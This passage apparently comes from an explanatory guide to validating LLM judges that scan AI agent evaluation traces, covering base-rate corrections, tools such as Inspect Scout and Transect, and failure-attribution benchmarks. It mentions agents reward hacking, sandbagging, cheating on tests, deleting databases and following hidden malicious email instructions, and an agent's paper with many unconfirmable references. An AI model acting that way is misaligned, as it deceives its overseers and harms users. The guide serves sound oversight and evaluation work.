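To validate the judge, the evaluator needs human labels on traces that weren't used to write the rubric. The labellers shouldn't see the judge's answers, and several people should label each trace when the question requires judgement, such as whether a hint was decisive. Dubois and colleagues add that the evaluator needs to validate the whole setup again after changing the judge's model, because models respond differently to the same rubric.

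Evaluators who have an AI assistant build the judge also need to read the judge's code. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) found that coding assistants wrote sensible rubrics based on meaning but implemented them by counting keywords. Anyone who read only the rubrics would not know that the judge worked like the keyword search that had failed on Cybench.

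### From flagged traces to a true rate

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 traces and a behaviour occurs in 2% of them. The judge flags 90% of the traces with the behaviour (its sensitivity) and leaves 97% of the other traces unflagged (its specificity).

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 180 | 294 | 474 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 9,506 | 9,526 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

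Only 180 of the 474 flagged traces, or 38%, are real cases. The judge wrongly flags 3% of the traces without the behaviour, but there are 49 times as many of these as traces with it. An evaluator who reported the flagged share would report a rate of 4.7%, more than twice the true rate of 2%.

The flagged share is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

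Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In this example, that is (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0174/0.87 = 0.02, or 2%.

The formula is very sensitive to specificity when the behaviour is rare. Assuming a specificity of 98% would raise the estimate to 3.1%, while 96% would lower it to 0.9% and 95% would make it negative. If the judge correctly leaves 194 of 200 validation traces unflagged, its specificity could be anywhere from about 94% to 99%, which is far too wide a range for measuring a rate of 2%.

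The mix of traces in the validation set also affects the share of flags that are correct. Evaluators often include about equal numbers of traces with and without a behaviour to get enough examples of both. With 100 of each, this judge would flag 90 real cases and three false ones, so 97% of its flags would be correct. On the 10,000 traces, only 38% are. Evaluators can apply the sensitivity and specificity from a balanced set to the full set of traces, but not the share of correct flags or the F1 score.

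When a behaviour is rare, people can read all 474 flagged traces and remove the false alarms. This would confirm 180 cases, but it wouldn't show how many the judge had missed, so they also need to read a random sample of the unflagged traces. If they read 500 and find no cases, up to about 0.6% of the unflagged traces (about 57) could still contain the behaviour, at 95% confidence, so the true total could be from 180 to 237. They can narrow this range by reading more of the traces where a miss is likely, such as those a second judge flagged, and weighting the results to allow for the uneven sampling.

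A judge's error rates can also differ between agents. If a judge finds 90% of the cases in an older model's traces but only 60% in a newer model's, perhaps because the newer model writes less about what it is doing, it will find a third fewer cases in the newer model's traces even if the true rate is the same. Comparing models therefore requires human labels on traces from each model.

For finding rare incidents, such as deleted databases, Kirgis and colleagues recommend a judge that misses as few as possible, because people can easily check the few traces it flags.

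### Docent, Inspect Scout and Transect

Evaluators don't have to build all of this themselves. Three of the available tools help with different kinds of checks.

| Tool | What it lets an evaluator check |
|---|---|
| Docent, from Transluce | Whether a suspected pattern recurs across many traces, by searching and questioning them interactively |
| Inspect Scout, from Meridian Labs and UK AISI | How often a defined behaviour occurs, and how well the judge's labels match human ones |
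| Transect, from UK AISI and Meridian Labs | When each activity happened in a long run, and what sub-agents and people were doing at the time |

Kirgis and colleagues used Docent to find the faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* accepts traces from several other systems, including Claude Code, and can scan thousands of them with either language models or simple pattern searches. Each result includes the judge's explanation and links to the messages it refers to, so a reviewer can check a label in seconds. METR's *Running Scout Scans* lists ready-made judges for reward hacking, broken environments and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how such tools helped the center find and fix examples of cheating in its own tests.

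Transect builds on Inspect Scout and is meant for runs too long for anyone to read in full. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) demonstrated it on a single AI research task. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 received a brief based on a finished but unpublished machine-learning paper by human authors. It had to develop a way to detect when changes in incoming data would make a model less accurate, test the method and write its own paper. A human operator could solve practical problems by chat but did not direct the research.

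The run produced almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from sub-agents. Transect put the recorded events on a timeline, including 79 launches of sub-agents and 57 messages from the operator. A judge then labeled each of the main agent's 580 outputs by the kind of research activity it involved.

The run began with a long setup of permissions and tools, during which the operator sent many of the messages. The agent then alternated between building tests and running them, and spent the last part writing and reviewing its paper. Writing and self-review used about three-quarters of the 14.5 million tokens that the tool counted as new work, while coming up with solutions used about 22,000. The judge labelled only two of the 580 outputs "Hypothesising" and 56 "Reflecting".

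This is good evidence of where the agent's effort went, but weaker evidence that it had few ideas. The judge could give each output only one main label, so it may have missed hypotheses that came up during other work. It also labelled only the main agent's outputs, and in both cases of hypothesising the main agent passed the work to a sub-agent. Pilditch and colleagues call a missing label weak evidence that a behaviour was absent.

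The judge labeled every output five times and gave the same research label all five times for 81.7% of them. Most of the labels are therefore stable, but their accuracy is unknown because there were no human labels to compare them with.

The timeline also shows no sign that the operator's messages set off new phases of work. A new phase began within three steps after 18 of the 57 messages (32%). The judge divided the run into 129 phases, and if the changes of phase had been evenly spread, about half of all randomly chosen moments would have had one in the next three steps. The operator did supply permissions and credentials that the agent needed, and only reruns without that help could show how far the agent would have got.

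Looking up the papers' references in three public registries was one of the most useful checks, and it didn't involve a judge. The researchers couldn't confirm 18 of the 46 references in the agent's paper, compared with 4 of the 69 in the human one. An unconfirmed reference isn't necessarily invented, but a reviewer can use the list to decide which ones to check first.

### Finding the decisive error

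When a run fails, an evaluator wants to know which mistake caused the failure and who made it. Working this out is much harder for a judge than recognizing a refusal, because agents make many mistakes that turn out not to matter. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports on 50 failed runs in which people marked every error. They found 381, and the agents later repaired 205 of them. Each run had only one critical error.

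*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) describes an agent planning a trip that recorded nightly hotel prices as the price of two nights. The mistake remained after several rounds of checking, even though the agents corrected a different part of the budget. A judge that looks for the last error in the trace would miss it.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. It contains failures from 127 multi-agent systems. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. The judge was better at identifying the agent when it saw the whole log at once, and better at identifying the step when it went through the log step by step.

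Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on Who&When. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 new failures with fuller records, and Zhang and colleagues collected 1,140 much longer ones.

| Test | Judge | Right agent or role | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
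| Zheng and colleagues, traces averaging 9 steps | Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% |
| Zheng and colleagues, traces averaging 29 steps | Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 36% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | Average for the best method without reruns | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | The same method | 54% | 17% |
| Zhang and colleagues, traces averaging 156 steps | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, best older method | 28% | 13% |
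| Zhang and colleagues, the same traces | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, new method | 51% | 24% |

The percentages for the 29-step traces are consistent with a test set of only about 28 traces. If so, the true rate behind the 36% could be anywhere from 21% to 54%. The 51% for roles on the longest traces is only 11 points above the 40% that would come from always naming the most common role for each kind of task. On 200 of these traces, the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step in 13% to 30% of cases, depending on the method.

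Accuracy generally falls as traces get longer. The method in *DeFA* (2026) found the exact step in 52.7% of Who&When traces, using about nine model calls per trace. For traces of 33 to 130 steps, it succeeded in only 17.2%.

In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the judge's step-level accuracy fell by almost half when the agents' inputs and the description of the system were removed from the record. An agent may do something foolish because it received a foolish instruction, and a judge that sees only what the agent wrote can't tell whether that happened. Rerunning the system from the suspected step raised accuracy slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%.

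People also often disagree about the decisive step. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators labelled the same trace, they chose the same role in 66% of cases and the same step in only 40%. In 38% of cases, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements, but a judge that doesn't match the final label may still have given an answer a careful person would give.

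Some of this disagreement is about what "decisive" means. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 5 and a fact-checking agent misses it at step 7. Zhang and colleagues' rules place the decisive error at step 5, where the invented fact entered the run, while Chen and colleagues' rules place it at step 7, because the run could still have recovered until the fact-checking agent missed the error. An evaluator who wants to know which agent needs improving has to choose a definition first.

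In other cases, no agent is responsible. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 45% of the hand-crafted failures in Who&When ended when a provider's content filter crashed the run and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels can't represent this. A judge whose rubric always requires a responsible agent will name one anyway, so the rubric needs options for the scaffold, the provider and the people involved.

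Judges identify the exact step correctly in at most about half of cases, so a judge's answer is better used as a list of places to look than as a finding. An evaluator can ask the judge for the five most likely steps with citations, read the entries around each, and rerun the task from the ones that still seem plausible.

### Who judges the judge

An automated judge needs checking, and if another model does the checking, someone has to check that model too. Kirgis and colleagues consider this objection and another about cost. Having leading models read million-token traces several times is expensive, and an evaluator with a fixed budget might learn more from extra runs or tasks.

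They reply that a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge, because looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They also argue that judging costs less than the alternatives, since the judge reads the full trace only a few times. They add that an evaluator learns more from reading a small set of traces closely than from additional runs.

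The first part of the reply holds for behaviours that a reader can recognize from the text, such as the refusals on Cybench, but not for finding the decisive error, where judges are often wrong and people disagree. Human labels can end the regress only when people can agree on them. For some claims, such as that a file was deleted, an outside record is even better than a human label.

Good overall agreement can also hide poor individual judgements. Zhou and colleagues compared a model's verdicts on pairs of evaluation systems with those of human experts. The model picked the same overall winner as the experts in 39 of 40 cases, but agreed with them on only 75% of the 200 separate judgements behind those results. The experts preferred Zhou and colleagues' own system in 79.5% of the comparisons, so a judge that always chose that system would have matched the experts' separate judgements about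 as often as the model did.

The argument about computing costs is sound because an agent usually rereads its history at every step. If a run has 200 steps and each adds 5,000 tokens, the history reaches a million tokens, but the model has processed about 100 million. A judge that reads the finished trace five times processes five million. The saving in money is smaller because providers charge less for text that a model has recently read, but judging a run will still usually cost much less than repeating it.

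Reviewers' time may cost more than the computing. At ten minutes each, the 474 flagged traces in the earlier example would take 79 hours to read, and the sample of unflagged traces would add to that. Evaluators also have to repeat some of this work whenever they change the judge's model. For a small study, having people read every trace may be cheaper than using a judge.

The reply is weakest when the judge and the agent are the same model. Dubois and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, and used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge all 45 runs. It gave itself the highest average trust score, 95.1 out of 100, with GPT-5 second at 80.6.

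Almost all of that lead comes from two of the nine tasks. GPT-5 scored 30 on both, the cap for a critical failure, while the two models averaged about 95 and 96 on the other seven. One of the two tasks involved an email with hidden malicious instructions. The framework classified Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour there as "unsafe compliance" and GPT-5's as safe through incompetence, yet it gave 91 to Claude and 30 to GPT-5. With one run per model on each task and no human labels, the results can't show whether the judge favoured itself, but people should read those traces before anyone relies on this ranking.

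Transect's demonstration also used Claude Opus 4.7 as both agent and judge. It didn't rank models, so favouritism is less of a concern than shared blind spots. A model may not notice a mistake that it would make itself, and running the judge several times doesn't fix this. If five independent judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 94% of the time. But if all five make the same mistakes because they are the same model, the vote is still right only 80% of the time, and the judges agree unanimously even when they are wrong.

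Kirgis and colleagues partly avoided the problem on τ-Bench Airline by using judges from two companies, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator can also measure favouritism directly by having two models judge the same traces, half produced by each, with the agents' names removed, and having people label a sample from each half. If each judge misses more faults in the traces it produced than the other judge does, the evaluator can estimate the bias and use a judge from a third company.
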